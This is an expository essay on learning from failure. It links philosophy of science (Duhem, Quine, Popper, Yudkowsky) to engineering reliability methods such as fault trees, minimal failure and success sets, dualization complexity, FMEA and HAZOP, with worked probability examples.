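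Failed plans present the same difficulty. Suppose a café opens on a side street during a recession, charges high prices, hires an inexperienced cook and closes within a year. The closure shows that this combination failed, but not which parts of it to avoid. An owner who draws the wrong lesson will rule out good plans and may repeat the real mistake.

Two puzzles in astronomy show that similar failures can have different causes. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed there was another planet, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, but the search for another planet failed, and the solution was to replace Newton's theory with Einstein's. The philosopher Donald Gillies notes that the two anomalies looked very similar at first.

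Duhem also objected to elimination as a route to the truth. Proof by contradiction works in geometry because a statement and its negation leave no third possibility. To argue that way in physics, a physicist would have to list every hypothesis that could explain the phenomena and refute all but one. But Duhem wrote that "the physicist is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". Arago had assumed that light was either a stream of projectiles or a wave in a medium called the ether. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that it could be an electrical disturbance instead.

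In 1905 Einstein brought back particles of light in a new form. Newton's system as a whole remained refuted, but the broader conclusion that light does not consist of particles did not hold up. Anyone listing failures must also choose how broad a conclusion to draw from each one. After a café fails, "Do not open this café again, in this street, at these prices" is a safe entry but rules out almost nothing, while "Do not open cafés" rules out much more but is probably wrong.

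W. V. Quine took Duhem's point further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". In his view, anyone can keep holding any statement true by changing enough other beliefs, even if he has to plead hallucination. Philosophers often join the two arguments under the name "Duhem–Quine thesis". Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem did not go as far as Quine, since being unable to refute an isolated hypothesis conclusively does not mean that every hypothesis can always be saved. A stubborn planner could use Quine's claim to excuse any plan for ever, whereas Duhem's is a reason for care in assigning blame.

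Popper accepted that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because someone can always question the result or add an assumption. He proposed rules to keep scientists from abusing this freedom. They should accept a new assumption that rescues a theory only if it makes the theory easier to test, and they should count a theory as refuted only when a reproducible effect contradicts it. Assuming another planet beyond Uranus was acceptable under the first rule because astronomers could look for the planet. A café owner who blames bad luck has nothing to check, but one who blames the recession can meet the same standard by predicting that a similar café will do well in better times, and then checking.

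Popper's demand for a reproducible effect also weakens Taleb's claim about the power of a single observation. One closed café on a side street is not much evidence that side streets are bad locations. Few people could afford to close ten cafés to find out why they fail, but most people can study cafés that others have closed, which is a good reason to follow Munger's advice to learn from other people's experience.

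### Reversed stupidity

Knowing what failed does not justify doing the opposite. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in a December 2007 blog post, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, and again in a 2011 debate about political psychology in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He imagined a friend who is wrong 99% of the time on controversial yes-or-no questions. Anyone could be right 99% of the time by reversing the friend's answers. But to be wrong so reliably, the friend would have to gather and process evidence as well as an expert. Ordinary foolish people are much less consistent. If someone answers at random, they are right half the time, and reversing their answers does no better.

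Most practical questions have more than two possible answers, which makes reversal even less useful. If there are ten possible answers, ruling one out leaves nine. A summary of the argument, posted on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the precision needed to get something right with the "million ways to get it wrong".

The four steps of inversion advise avoiding failures, and the argument does not count against that advice. Too much water kills a houseplant. An owner who avoids overwatering still has to find the right amount, but one who does the opposite and never waters the plant will also kill it.

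Yudkowsky also gave a condition for treating bad company as evidence. The existence of flying-saucer cults is no evidence against aliens, he argued, unless such cults would be less likely if aliens existed. For a list of failures, the corresponding test is whether a feature is more common among failures than among successes:

P(feature | failure) > P(feature | success)

A feature belongs on a list of warning signs only if it is more common among failures than among successes. If 90% of the founders of failed companies worked long hours, and 90% of successful founders did too, long hours do not belong on the list. Someone who studies only failures cannot make this comparison.

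*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people's bad reasons for believing a claim can sometimes help us judge it. In its example, two respected Mormon archaeologists publish surprising claims on the same day. One reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound about equally unlikely, but Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the first, so a Mormon archaeologist might make it even without good evidence. The second has no such explanation and deserves more attention.

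Suppose a claim starts with a 1% probability of being true, and an unbiased archaeologist is ten times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. Her paper then raises the probability to about 9%. If she is instead biased and would have published the claim whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 1%. Discovering her bias can therefore cancel the increase, but it cannot push the probability below 1%.

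One commenter on the reply pointed out that failure does count against a claim when many people who badly want to find evidence for it have searched for a long time and found very little, because the evidence probably does not exist. Similarly, a careless attempt that fails reveals little about a plan, but if many capable and well-funded people have tried the plan and failed, the next attempt will probably fail too.

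## Whether failures are easier to list than successes

Inversion would have a clear practical advantage if failures were easier to list than successes. Engineers who study how machines break down have argued that failures are easier to list. A much older tradition holds that there are many ways to fail and only one way to succeed. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters counted different things.

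### Four arguments from engineering

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) made the fullest case for the engineers' view in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. They wrote it for NASA to teach the use of fault trees, diagrams that break one unwanted event down into the faults that could cause it. They gave four reasons for analysing a machine's failures rather than its successes: people agree more easily about failure, failures are distinct events, there are fewer of them, and their probabilities are easier to combine.

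Their example of agreement is an aircraft meant to fly high and fast, travel far without refuelling and carry a big load. The finished aircraft will trade some of these qualities for others, so people may disagree about whether it is a success, but they will hardly dispute that a crash is a failure.

This compares a clear failure with a borderline success. People who disagree about whether a slow but economical aircraft is a success also disagree about whether it is a failure. A crash is only the worst of the outcomes that aren't successes, as misery was in Carson's speech. Still, engineers benefit from starting with crashes, because they can work on preventing them before anyone has decided how fast the aircraft should be.

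For lesser failures, the advantage disappears. Later in the handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise engineers to define success first and then define failure as not achieving it. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, it fails when two pumps fail. Engineers have to agree on what the system needs before they can agree on that definition of failure.

Even choosing the worst event can be difficult. *Fault Tree for Safety*, a Boeing guide for managers and designers, cautioned that the obvious choice may be wrong. A lawnmower manufacturer might think first of injury to the operator. But it could worry more, because of the threat of lawsuits, about a blade flying off and killing a passer-by, and the most useful event to analyse may be the loss of the nut that holds the blade.

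The argument about distinct events is that a failure such as "valve does not open" either happens or does not, whereas efficiency and usefulness vary by degree. Tröger (2013), in the lecture slides *Dependability Modeling*, says that "The car drives fast" is harder to model than "The car stops driving". But Stamatelatos and colleagues admit that partial failures are also hard to model, such as when a valve opens halfway, a third of the way, or almost fully.

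Their own example of a drive to work shows how gradual failure can be. The driver wants to arrive at 8:30 and will accept 9:00. Their scale runs from a perfect journey to a fatal accident, with a lost hubcap, traffic congestion, a flat tyre and a minor accident in between. Broken windscreen wipers appear at three points on it, for clear weather, light rain and heavy rain. A 9:00 deadline would divide these journeys into two kinds, but it would define success just as clearly as failure. The argument works best for parts that break suddenly and is weaker for health, marriages and businesses, which often decline by degrees.

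### Adding small probabilities

Suppose a machine has ten parts that must all work, and each independently fails with probability 0.001. Adding the ten probabilities gives 0.01 as the chance that the machine fails, and the exact figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996. Addition overcounts cases in which more than one part fails. It also overcounted with the 253 pairs in the birthday problem, but here such cases are rare, so the error is tiny. An engineer who starts from the probabilities of success has to multiply ten numbers close to 1 instead of adding ten small ones.

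Adding the probabilities stops working when failures are common. If each of ten parts fails with probability 0.1, addition gives 1, which would make failure certain, but the exact figure is about 0.65. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate method once the sum exceeds 0.1. They also describe one such method, the binary decision diagram, which a computer can use to calculate the probability exactly.

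The shortcut also works for successes when successes are rare. Someone who makes ten independent applications, each with a 0.001 chance of success, can add the chances to get nearly the exact probability that at least one succeeds. The shortcut is therefore a reason to analyse whichever outcome is unlikely, which is failure for spacecraft and nuclear plants but success for a first novel or a lottery ticket.

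The handbook works through one example in both directions. Two valves sit side by side in a system that operates in two phases. In each phase, at least one valve must open, and both must be shut by the end. A valve fails to open with probability 0.0001 and fails to shut with probability 0.0002. If one valve fails to open, the other can still open, so an engineer can ignore single failures of this kind. The system fails if either valve fails to shut in either phase, which gives a failure probability of 4 × 0.0002 = 0.0008.

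Working from success takes longer. The engineer must calculate and add the probabilities of three scenarios: both valves work throughout, one fails to open in the first phase while the other works throughout, or one fails to open in the second phase while everything else works. The total is about 0.9992, which agrees with the other answer. Much of the effort saved by working from failure comes from ignoring double failures. Both valves fail to open in the same phase only about once in 100 million times, so leaving this out has a negligible effect on the answer.

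The failure calculation also shows a weakness in the design. A single valve would fail with a probability of about 2 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) = 0.0006, which is less than 0.0008. The second valve protects against a failure to open, but it can also fail to shut.

### The Minuteman missile

Stamatelatos and colleagues concede that in theory there are infinitely many ways both to succeed and to fail, but say that in practice there are generally more ways to succeed. Their evidence is an analysis of Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Engineers drew only three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition, and a faulty launch. These provided "a complete overview of the complex Minuteman system", whereas a success analysis might require several hundred models for different definitions of success.

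But the three unwanted events were the engineers' starting point, and each event can have a great many causes. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, a 1963 document about one version of the Minuteman system, shows the scale of the work. It names two unwanted events, inadvertent launch and faulty launch, and divides the analysis into five parts, which include tests, maintenance equipment and the missile on alert. Seven contractors had to prepare detailed trees for their own equipment and continue each branch down to faults whose probability they could easily support with evidence. They were to meet every month, and one contractor was to combine their work.

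The three trees also leave out an important failure, a missile that does not launch when ordered. A missile without fuel would avoid all three unwanted events but be useless as a weapon. The trees covered the failures people feared most, while the several hundred models would have covered everything people might want from the missile. Comparing the two numbers therefore does little to show whether failures are fewer than successes.

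### Aristotle and Anna Karenina

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "it is possible to fail in many ways", while "to succeed is possible only in one way". He added that this is why it is easy to miss the mark and difficult to hit it. He was discussing virtue, which he placed between vices of excess and deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between rashness and cowardice. If only one degree of boldness is right in a given situation, there are infinitely many ways to get it wrong.

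Every wrong degree is either too much or too little, so a list of failure modes needs only two entries. The number of ways to fail therefore depends on how finely one divides them. Aristotle also named some feelings and actions that are wrong in any amount, including envy, spite, theft and murder. Carson's list included envy too. A person can simply avoid these, but someone who has learned not to be a coward still has to find the right amount of boldness.

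Leo Tolstoy's novel *Anna Karenina* opens with a similar thought: "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." Under the Anna Karenina principle, named after the novel, an undertaking with several essential requirements fails if even one is missing. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the principle in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), where he used it to explain why people have domesticated so few large mammals. A suitable species must meet all six of these requirements: it must have the right diet, growth rate, temperament and social structure, breed in captivity and not panic easily.

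### What to count

A machine with ten parts, each either working or broken, can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If it runs only when all ten parts work, one state is a success and the other 1,023 are failures. This kind of count supports Aristotle and Tolstoy.

There is no need to list all 1,023 failures. If a broken part 3 stops the machine, then broken parts 3 and 7 will stop it too, so the second failure adds nothing to the list. Engineers therefore list only minimal failure sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that cause failure. This machine has ten of them, one for each part. It has only one minimal success set, or smallest combination of working parts that is enough for success, and that set contains all ten parts.

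These two ways of counting reconcile Tolstoy with Munger, who told the graduates that there is little originality in the common disasters of mankind. A family that needs ten things to be happy can be unhappy in 1,023 ways, but each involves one or more of the same ten faults.

If any one part is enough to run the machine, the figures reverse. The only failure state is the one in which all ten parts are broken, so there is one minimal failure set, containing all ten, and ten minimal success sets of one part each.

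Most machines fall between these extremes. Suppose at least 8 of the 10 parts must work. Any 8 parts form a minimal success set, and there are 45 ways to choose them. Any 3 broken parts leave only 7 working, so the minimal failure sets are the 120 possible groups of 3. If only 3 of the 10 must work, there are 120 minimal success sets and 45 minimal failure sets. In general, when k of n parts must work,

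failure sets ÷ success sets = k/(n − k + 1)

The more of its parts a machine needs, the more minimal failure sets it has for each minimal success set. The cooling system that needs two of its three pumps has three of each, because any two working pumps are enough for success and any two broken ones are enough for failure.

Much larger differences arise when parts have backups. A machine might have 20 pairs of parts and need at least one working part from each pair. It fails only if both parts of some pair break, so it has 20 minimal failure sets. Each minimal success set contains one part from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. The counts are reversed if the machine instead needs both parts of a pair to work but only needs one such pair. It then has 20 minimal success sets and 1,048,576 minimal failure sets.

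| Machine | Share of states that are failures | Minimal failure sets | Minimal success sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parts, all must work | 99.9% | 10 | 1 |
| Ten parts, 8 must work | 94.5% | 120 | 45 |
| Ten parts, 3 must work | 5.5% | 45 | 120 |
| Ten parts, any one is enough | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Twenty pairs, one part of each must work | 99.7% | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| Twenty pairs, one complete pair is enough | 0.3% | 1,048,576 | 20 |

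For the machine with a backup for every part, failures are harder to list than successes if every state is listed, but easier if only minimal sets are. About 99.7% of its states are failures, because a state picked at random almost always has at least one of the 20 pairs with both parts broken. Yet its list of minimal failure sets is more than 50,000 times shorter than its list of minimal success sets. Neither count measures how likely the machine is to fail. If each part independently breaks with probability 0.001, the machine fails with a probability of only about 0.00002 (20 × 0.001²).

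Many aerospace systems have backups, which helps explain why the handbook's claim seemed right to engineers. But backups do not always make the list of failures short. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that some large fault trees have more than a million minimal failure sets. Suppose a machine has two chains of 1,000 parts each, and either chain can do the job alone. It has only two minimal success sets, one for each chain. The machine fails when at least one part in each chain is broken, which gives 1,000 × 1,000 minimal failure sets.

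Engineers deal with such numbers by ignoring combinations whose probability is below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10% to 20% of the basic faults contribute significantly to the probability of failure. So engineers may work from a short list even when the full list is enormous, but they need probability estimates to shorten it.

The arrangement of the backups also matters. Tröger presents a theorem that giving each part its own backup is at least as good as duplicating the whole system. For example, forty parts can form twenty pairs or two chains of twenty. The pairs have 20 minimal failure sets and the chains have 400, and every set contains two parts. If each part independently fails with probability 0.1, the machine with pairs works about 82% of the time and the one with chains about 23%.

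### How each list determines the other

A small example from Eiter, Makino and Gottlob (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization*, can serve as a model of a concert. The concert needs electric power. It also needs either Ann, who can both sing and play the piano, or a separate pianist and singer. The two lists are:

- Minimal success sets: power and Ann; power, the pianist and the singer.
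- Minimal failure sets: no power; no Ann and no pianist; no Ann and no singer.

Every success set shares at least one member with every failure set. Otherwise, everything in the success set could be available while everything in the failure set was missing, and the concert would both succeed and fail.

This gives a rule for turning one list into the other. A minimal success set is a group that includes at least one member of every minimal failure set and has no unnecessary members. In the concert, the group must include power because power is the only member of its failure set. Ann belongs to both of the other failure sets, so the group also needs either her or both the pianist and the singer. The same rule turns the success sets back into the failure sets, a relationship mathematicians call duality.

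The rule also makes the advice to avoid every listed failure more precise. An organiser needs to protect only one member of each failure set, so protecting the power and Ann is enough, even though the pianist and the singer are also on the list. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest calling minimal success sets "minimal prevention sets", because preventing every fault in one of them guarantees that the failure will not happen.

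A long list of successes is not necessarily a problem, because a person needs only one success set but has to block every failure set. In the machine with twenty pairs, a person can choose one part from each pair to get a working combination without looking at the other million. In the mirror-image machine, keeping one complete pair working is enough, so listing a million ways to fail would waste time.

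If losing one part of a system is enough to cause failure, that part belongs to every success set. Power belongs to both of the concert's success sets, so the organiser can secure it before deciding whom to hire. This is a strong logical argument for inversion, because asking what could ruin a project by itself identifies things that matter under every plan. It holds even if the rest of the list of failures is incomplete, though avoiding these faults is not enough for success.

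Duality holds only if repairing a part never makes things worse. A plant that can die from either too much or too little water fits the model only if the two count as separate faults. For the two valves, failing to open and failing to shut must also count as separate faults, because they have different effects.

### The cost of converting one list into the other

The simplest way to turn failure sets into success sets is to take the failure sets one at a time. For the concert, "no power" gives the group {power}. Adding "no Ann and no pianist" gives {power, Ann} and {power, pianist}. The last failure set, "no Ann and no singer", leaves {power, Ann} unchanged and expands {power, pianist} to {power, pianist, singer}. Adding Ann instead of the singer would also work, but the result would not be minimal because it would contain {power, Ann}.

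This method can produce far more groups partway through than it ends with. Suppose a machine has 40 parts, and any two broken parts stop it. It has 780 minimal failure sets but only 40 minimal success sets. If the method starts with twenty failure sets that share no parts, it produces 1,048,576 groups before it gets down to 40. Taking the failure sets in a better order avoids the problem here. Eiter and colleagues describe other cases, which Takata found, where no order keeps the work within a fixed power of the size of the two lists.

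Since the answer can be much longer than the original list, researchers compare the running time with N, the combined size of both lists. They want a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of N, such as N² or N³. Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan came close in 1996. Their faster algorithm takes time of about N raised to the power log N/log log N. Ignoring constants, this exponent grows slowly, from 4.6 when N is about a million to 7.5 when N is about a trillion.

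The algorithms test whether a given list of success sets matches a given list of failure sets. They first check simple requirements, such as whether every success set shares a part with every failure set. The simpler algorithm then picks a part that occurs in many sets and separately considers the case where that part works and the case where it is broken. Each case has smaller lists, and the algorithm repeats the process on them. If the success list is incomplete, the test can find a missing entry.

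A suitable part always exists because the two lists constrain each other. For any matching pair of lists, Eiter and colleagues give the inequality

Σ 2^(−size) ≥ 1

where the sum includes every set in both lists. For the concert, the failure sets contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 and the success sets 1/4 + 1/8, which makes 1.375. If all the sets were large, the sum would be too small, so at least one list must contain a fairly short set. With 1,024 sets in total, for example, some set has no more than ten parts. Every set in the other list must share a part with it, so at least one of those ten parts appears in a tenth or more of the other list.

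For more than 45 years, nobody knew whether a method with a fixed exponent was possible. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) proved in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* that no such method exists if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely used assumption concerns 3SAT puzzles, in which one must make each of a set of statements true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three statements. The assumption is that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of statements. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the original proof, which the three researchers reconstructed and checked.

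They showed how to turn any such puzzle into a list of failure sets and a list of success sets. The success list has an entry missing exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always check such a list quickly would therefore solve the puzzles faster than the hypothesis allows. It is still unknown whether the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP would rule out a method with a fixed exponent. A gap also remains between the proven minimum time and the time Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm takes.

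In *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, Elbassioni (2026) proved without any such hypothesis that both Fredman–Khachiyan algorithms need more than a fixed power of N on some inputs. In practice, the problem is often easier, and Elbassioni notes that working versions have run much faster than the theoretical limits suggested. Methods with a fixed exponent exist for some special cases. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, one is when no set in the original list has more than a fixed number of members, such as three.

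Munger remarked that asking how to help and asking how to hurt may "seem logically the same thing". These results show that even logically equivalent questions can differ greatly in difficulty. When failure is exactly the complement of success, complete lists of the two contain the same information, but one list may be tens of thousands of times longer than the other, and converting between them may be slow.

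### Which problems have which structure

Some goals, like the examination with three papers, have a fixed set of essential requirements, and inversion does not shorten the list. Thinking about failure may still remind someone of a forgotten requirement, but that benefit would come from how memory works rather than from the structure of the goal.

Other goals need only one success. A person looking for a job can be turned down many times and still succeed with one offer. They fail only if they get no offers, so asking what would guarantee failure produces little beyond "apply nowhere" or "be rejected everywhere". Asking where to apply is more useful. But each application may have several essential requirements, such as meeting the deadline and having the right licence, and a list of mistakes can help with those.

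Inversion saves the most work when there are several essential needs and more than one way to meet each. A hospital needs power, water and staff, and may have a backup for each. Many combinations of these would keep it open, but there are only a few ways to lose both the main supply and the backup for the same need. The handbook's claim that failures are fewer is correct here, provided that the backups are separate. If one flood can disable both the main power supply and the generator, that flood alone can close the hospital.

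When there are only a few routes to a goal, it is better to start from success. A traveller might get to a meeting by train or by car. The train journey requires a ticket, a running service and a taxi at the other end, while the drive requires a working car, fuel and an open road. This example has two success sets and nine minimal failure sets, each pairing one unmet requirement of the train journey with one of the drive. The traveller can choose a route and make sure its three requirements are met without listing the nine combinations.

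Munger's question about how to live probably combines several of these structures. People can live well with very different careers and friendships, which suggests that many good things can substitute for one another. If a few faults can each ruin any of these lives, it makes sense to avoid them before choosing among careers. Munger thought unreliability was such a fault, outweighing all of a person's virtues together. His examples do not establish that any fault on his list can ruin a life on its own. Many people drink without ruining their lives, so drinking may do its worst damage only in combination with other things, and there may be more than one way to avoid that damage.

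## How engineers list the ways a system can fail

Engineers have three standard procedures for listing the ways a system can fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from one unwanted event and work down to its causes. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each part and work up to what happens if it fails. In a hazard and operability study, they go through a process step by step and look for ways each step could depart from the design.

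### Working down from one event

H. Watson and A. Mearns developed fault tree analysis at Bell Telephone Laboratories to evaluate the Minuteman missile's launch control system for the US Air Force. Ericson (1999) dates their work to about 1961, and Boeing dates it to 1962. Boeing soon applied the method to the whole missile system, and the nuclear industry took up this kind of analysis after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

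An analyst needs a description of the system and of how people will use it. To calculate probabilities, she also needs data on how often its parts fail. The work then goes as follows:

1. Define the unwanted event.
2. Decide what to include in the system and how finely to divide it.
3. Find the immediate causes of the event. Link them with OR if any one is enough to cause it, or with AND if it takes all of them together.
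4. Treat each cause in the same way, stopping at faults simple enough to have known probabilities.
5. Work out the minimal failure sets and, if possible, their probabilities.
6. Decide what to change.

The analyst begins by supposing that the unwanted event has happened, just as people in a premortem imagine that a plan has already failed. The event she chooses determines the structure of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a pipe with two valves in a row. If the unwanted event is that no water arrives, either valve can cause it by blocking the flow, so the tree links them with OR. Both valves must let water through for it to arrive when it should not, so a tree for that event links them with AND.

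*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses a telephone to show how the problem determines what to include in the analysis. Someone who cannot hear the bell from the far end of the house can limit the analysis to the telephone and its surroundings, but someone who hears static must include the lines outside. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts go into too much detail more often than too little. A valve can have more than a hundred parts, and data on how often each one fails are scarce or nonexistent.

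When looking for causes, the analyst should take very small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. If no water is reaching it, she checks the pipe behind the tap, then the next valve, and so on. The water company may turn out to have shut off the supply, but starting there would skip every possible fault in between.

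The current international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006). A draft of its successor, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61025 Fault tree analysis (FTA)*, appeared in July 2026.

### Missing a nine o'clock exam

Suppose a student wants to know how she might miss a 9:00 exam. She has two alarms, and she can look for a taxi if her train does not run. Her fault tree, with the probability of each basic fault, looks like this:

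- Misses the exam (any one of these is enough)
  - Oversleeps (takes both)
    - Alarm fails: 0.02
    - Backup alarm fails: 0.05
  - Has no transport (takes both)
    - Train cancelled: 0.01
    - No taxi: 0.2
  - Goes to the wrong room: 0.001

If the faults are independent, the probabilities under an AND are multiplied. The student oversleeps with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and has no transport with probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. When the probabilities under an OR are small, the combined probability is roughly their sum, so her chance of missing the exam is about 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.004, or one in 250.

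The figure for taxis should be the chance of finding no taxi on a morning when the train has not run and other passengers want taxis too. If that chance is 0.6, her total risk doubles to 0.008.

Even without probabilities, the tree shows how many faults it takes to cause each failure. ASEMS Online's *Fault Tree Analysis*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, gives a rule of thumb for major hazards: minimal failure sets of one or two faults need more safeguards, sets of three or four may need a closer look, and sets of five or more are probably safe enough. This is only a rough guide, because a single fault can be less likely than a pair. For example, going to the wrong room is half as likely as the pair of faults that leaves the student without transport.

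Some systems have many single faults that no backup can cover. *Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis for Projects* (Hulett, Stephenson and colleagues, 2024) quotes an engineer who counted 344 of them on the James Webb Space Telescope. About 80% involved unfolding the telescope in space. NASA and its contractor responded with extra inspections and tests.

### Shared causes

Suppose both of the student's alarms are on one phone, and its battery dies overnight with probability 0.01. The battery alone can make her oversleep, so it is a new minimal failure set. Her chance of missing the exam rises from about 0.004 to about 0.014, or one in 71. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.05 is no longer valid, because the alarms no longer fail independently.

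Engineers call this a common cause failure. Other examples include a design flaw in every copy of a part and a maintenance crew that leaves several valves in the wrong position. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention valves installed backwards, a mistake nobody noticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards.

A rare shared cause can account for most of the risk of losing every backup. If three backups each fail with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, the chance of losing them all is at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

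In another example, a container for bringing samples back to Earth must have no more than a one in 10 million chance of leaking. A single rubber ring fails to seal it one time in 1,000. Three rings would all fail only one time in a billion if their failures were independent, but low temperature can stiffen all three, and one stray fibre can lie across them all. If 10% of failures affect every ring, the container leaks one time in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the limit.

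Adding a fourth ring would hardly help. The designers instead use different kinds of seals, with a metal seal between two rubber rings set in different planes, and a plug that fuses shut. Stamatelatos and colleagues assume that this cuts the shared fraction from 10% to 1%, lowering the risk to one in 100,000. A special tape to keep out dust, which fails one time in ten, reduces the risk to one in a million, which is still ten times too high. The risk is also almost exactly proportional to the shared fraction, so the result is only as reliable as the assumed 10% and 1%.

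Stamatelatos and colleagues regard a calculated probability of one in a billion or less as fictitious, because it generally means that the analyst has missed a more likely way for the event to happen. Analysts miss some of these partly because Stamatelatos and colleagues advise leaving out "human errors of commission", in which somebody does something unforeseen, since the possibilities are almost unlimited. Such errors affected the Webb telescope before launch. According to a 2018 review that Hulett and colleagues cite, engineers damaged its propulsion valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and human errors on the project cost $600 million and caused 18 months of delay.

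### Which repair matters most

If the student's two alarms are separate, half of her risk comes from transport. Making sure of a taxi would cut her chance of missing the exam from 0.004 to 0.002, which is more than she could achieve by perfecting either alarm. If both alarms are on one phone, the battery accounts for more than two thirds of the risk, and the best repair is different:

| Change, with both alarms on one phone | Chance of missing the exam |
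|---|---|
| None | 0.014 |
| Add a third alarm on the same phone (fails 0.05) | 0.013 |
| Check the room the day before | 0.013 |
| Make sure of a taxi | 0.012 |
| Move the backup alarm to a separate clock | 0.0045 |

A third alarm on the same phone barely helps, because a dead battery would silence all three. A separate clock removes most of the risk because it would still ring if the phone died. A student who overlooked the battery would book a taxi and leave the main problem unsolved.

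Engineers have standard measures for such comparisons. The "risk reduction worth" of a fault is how much the total risk would fall if that fault never happened, and engineers use it to decide what to improve. The "risk achievement worth" is how much the total risk would rise if the fault were certain, and they use it to decide what to keep in good order. With separate alarms, for instance, a cancelled train raises the student's chance of missing the exam from 0.004 to about 0.2. Engineers can also use these measures to identify faults that hardly matter. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that some organisations have used them to save as much as 40% of their resources without making the unwanted event more likely.

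### From failures to things to do

A fault tree can be turned into a success tree by replacing each event with its opposite and swapping AND and OR. The swap is necessary because "not both" means "at least one is not", and "not either" means "neither". The student with both alarms on one phone misses the exam if:

- the battery dies, OR
- the alarm fails AND the backup fails, OR
- there is no train AND no taxi, OR
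- she goes to the wrong room.

She therefore gets there if:

- the battery lasts, AND
- the alarm works OR the backup works, AND
- the train runs OR she finds a taxi, AND
- she goes to the right room.

The list of failures has become a list of things to do. The student must charge the phone, look up the room, set one of two alarms and arrange one of two kinds of transport, which gives four minimal success sets.

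Depending on just one of these sets is risky, because the student cannot guarantee that a train will run. If she relied on only one alarm and the train, she would reach the exam about 96% of the time, versus 98.6% with both backups. A success tree also leaves out whatever the fault tree leaves out. If the student needs an identity card to enter the exam but did not think of it, neither tree will include it.

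### Working up from each part

Failure mode and effects analysis is older than the fault tree. According to Rausand and Haugen's *History of Risk Assessment*, the US military published a guideline for it in 1949. Early in the Apollo programme, the estimated probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back safely was unacceptably low. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that this discouraged NASA from calculating such probabilities until after the Challenger space shuttle accident in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other methods that do not require numbers.

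The analysts begin with a list of parts, or of steps if they are studying a process, and produce a table with a row for each failure mode:

1. List the ways each part can fail.
2. Trace the effect of each failure on nearby parts and on the whole system.
3. Note its likely causes, how often it happens and any existing safeguards.
4. Decide which failures need action.

The current standard, which IEC (2018) publishes, includes examples from car making, software and services.

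An example with two amplifiers working side by side shows why it helps to separate the ways a part can fail. Each amplifier fails with probability 0.001. Assuming that any failure stops the system gives the crudest estimate of the system's failure probability, 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. But 90% of an amplifier's failures are "open" failures, in which it stops passing a signal and the other amplifier can carry on. Another 5% are short circuits, which always stop the system. The last 5% are spread across 28 other failure modes, such as a weak signal, which the analysts cautiously assume also stop the system.

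| Failure mode | Probability for each amplifier | Stops the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 9×10⁻⁴ | No |
| Short circuit | 5×10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 28 others | 5×10⁻⁵ | Assumed |

Counting only the critical failures of both amplifiers gives 4 × 5×10⁻⁵ = 2×10⁻⁴, a tenth of the first estimate. Half of that comes from the cautious assumption about the 28 other modes, so the true figure could be as low as 10⁻⁴.

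The table treats each fault on its own, so it leaves out the case in which both amplifiers fail open. If they fail independently, this case adds less than one in a million to the probability of failure, which is negligible. But if 10% of open failures had a cause that affected both amplifiers, it would add about 9×10⁻⁵, raising the total by nearly half. Analysts can extend the table to pairs of faults, but a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, even if each part can fail in only one way.

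Working up from the parts can reveal effects the analyst was not looking for. The student's fault tree includes an alarm that does not ring at 7:00. A list of all the ways an alarm can fail would also include ringing at the wrong time, such as during the exam. This does not belong in the tree because it would not make her miss the exam. However, the examiners might send her out for the noise.

Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods to get a complete set of accidents. They advise against building a fault tree by joining several tables, because the tables do not show how faults combine, but a table can help to check a tree. They also warn that the work is futile if it becomes form-filling, and that no analyst can cover a complex system alone.

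### Asking how each step could go wrong

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s for chemical plants. It starts between causes and effects, with a departure from what the designers intended. A team that includes people who designed the plant and people who run it takes drawings of the process and does the following:

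1. Divide the process into sections or steps.
2. State what should happen at each one, such as the intended flow and temperature.
3. Apply a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", to each of these intentions.
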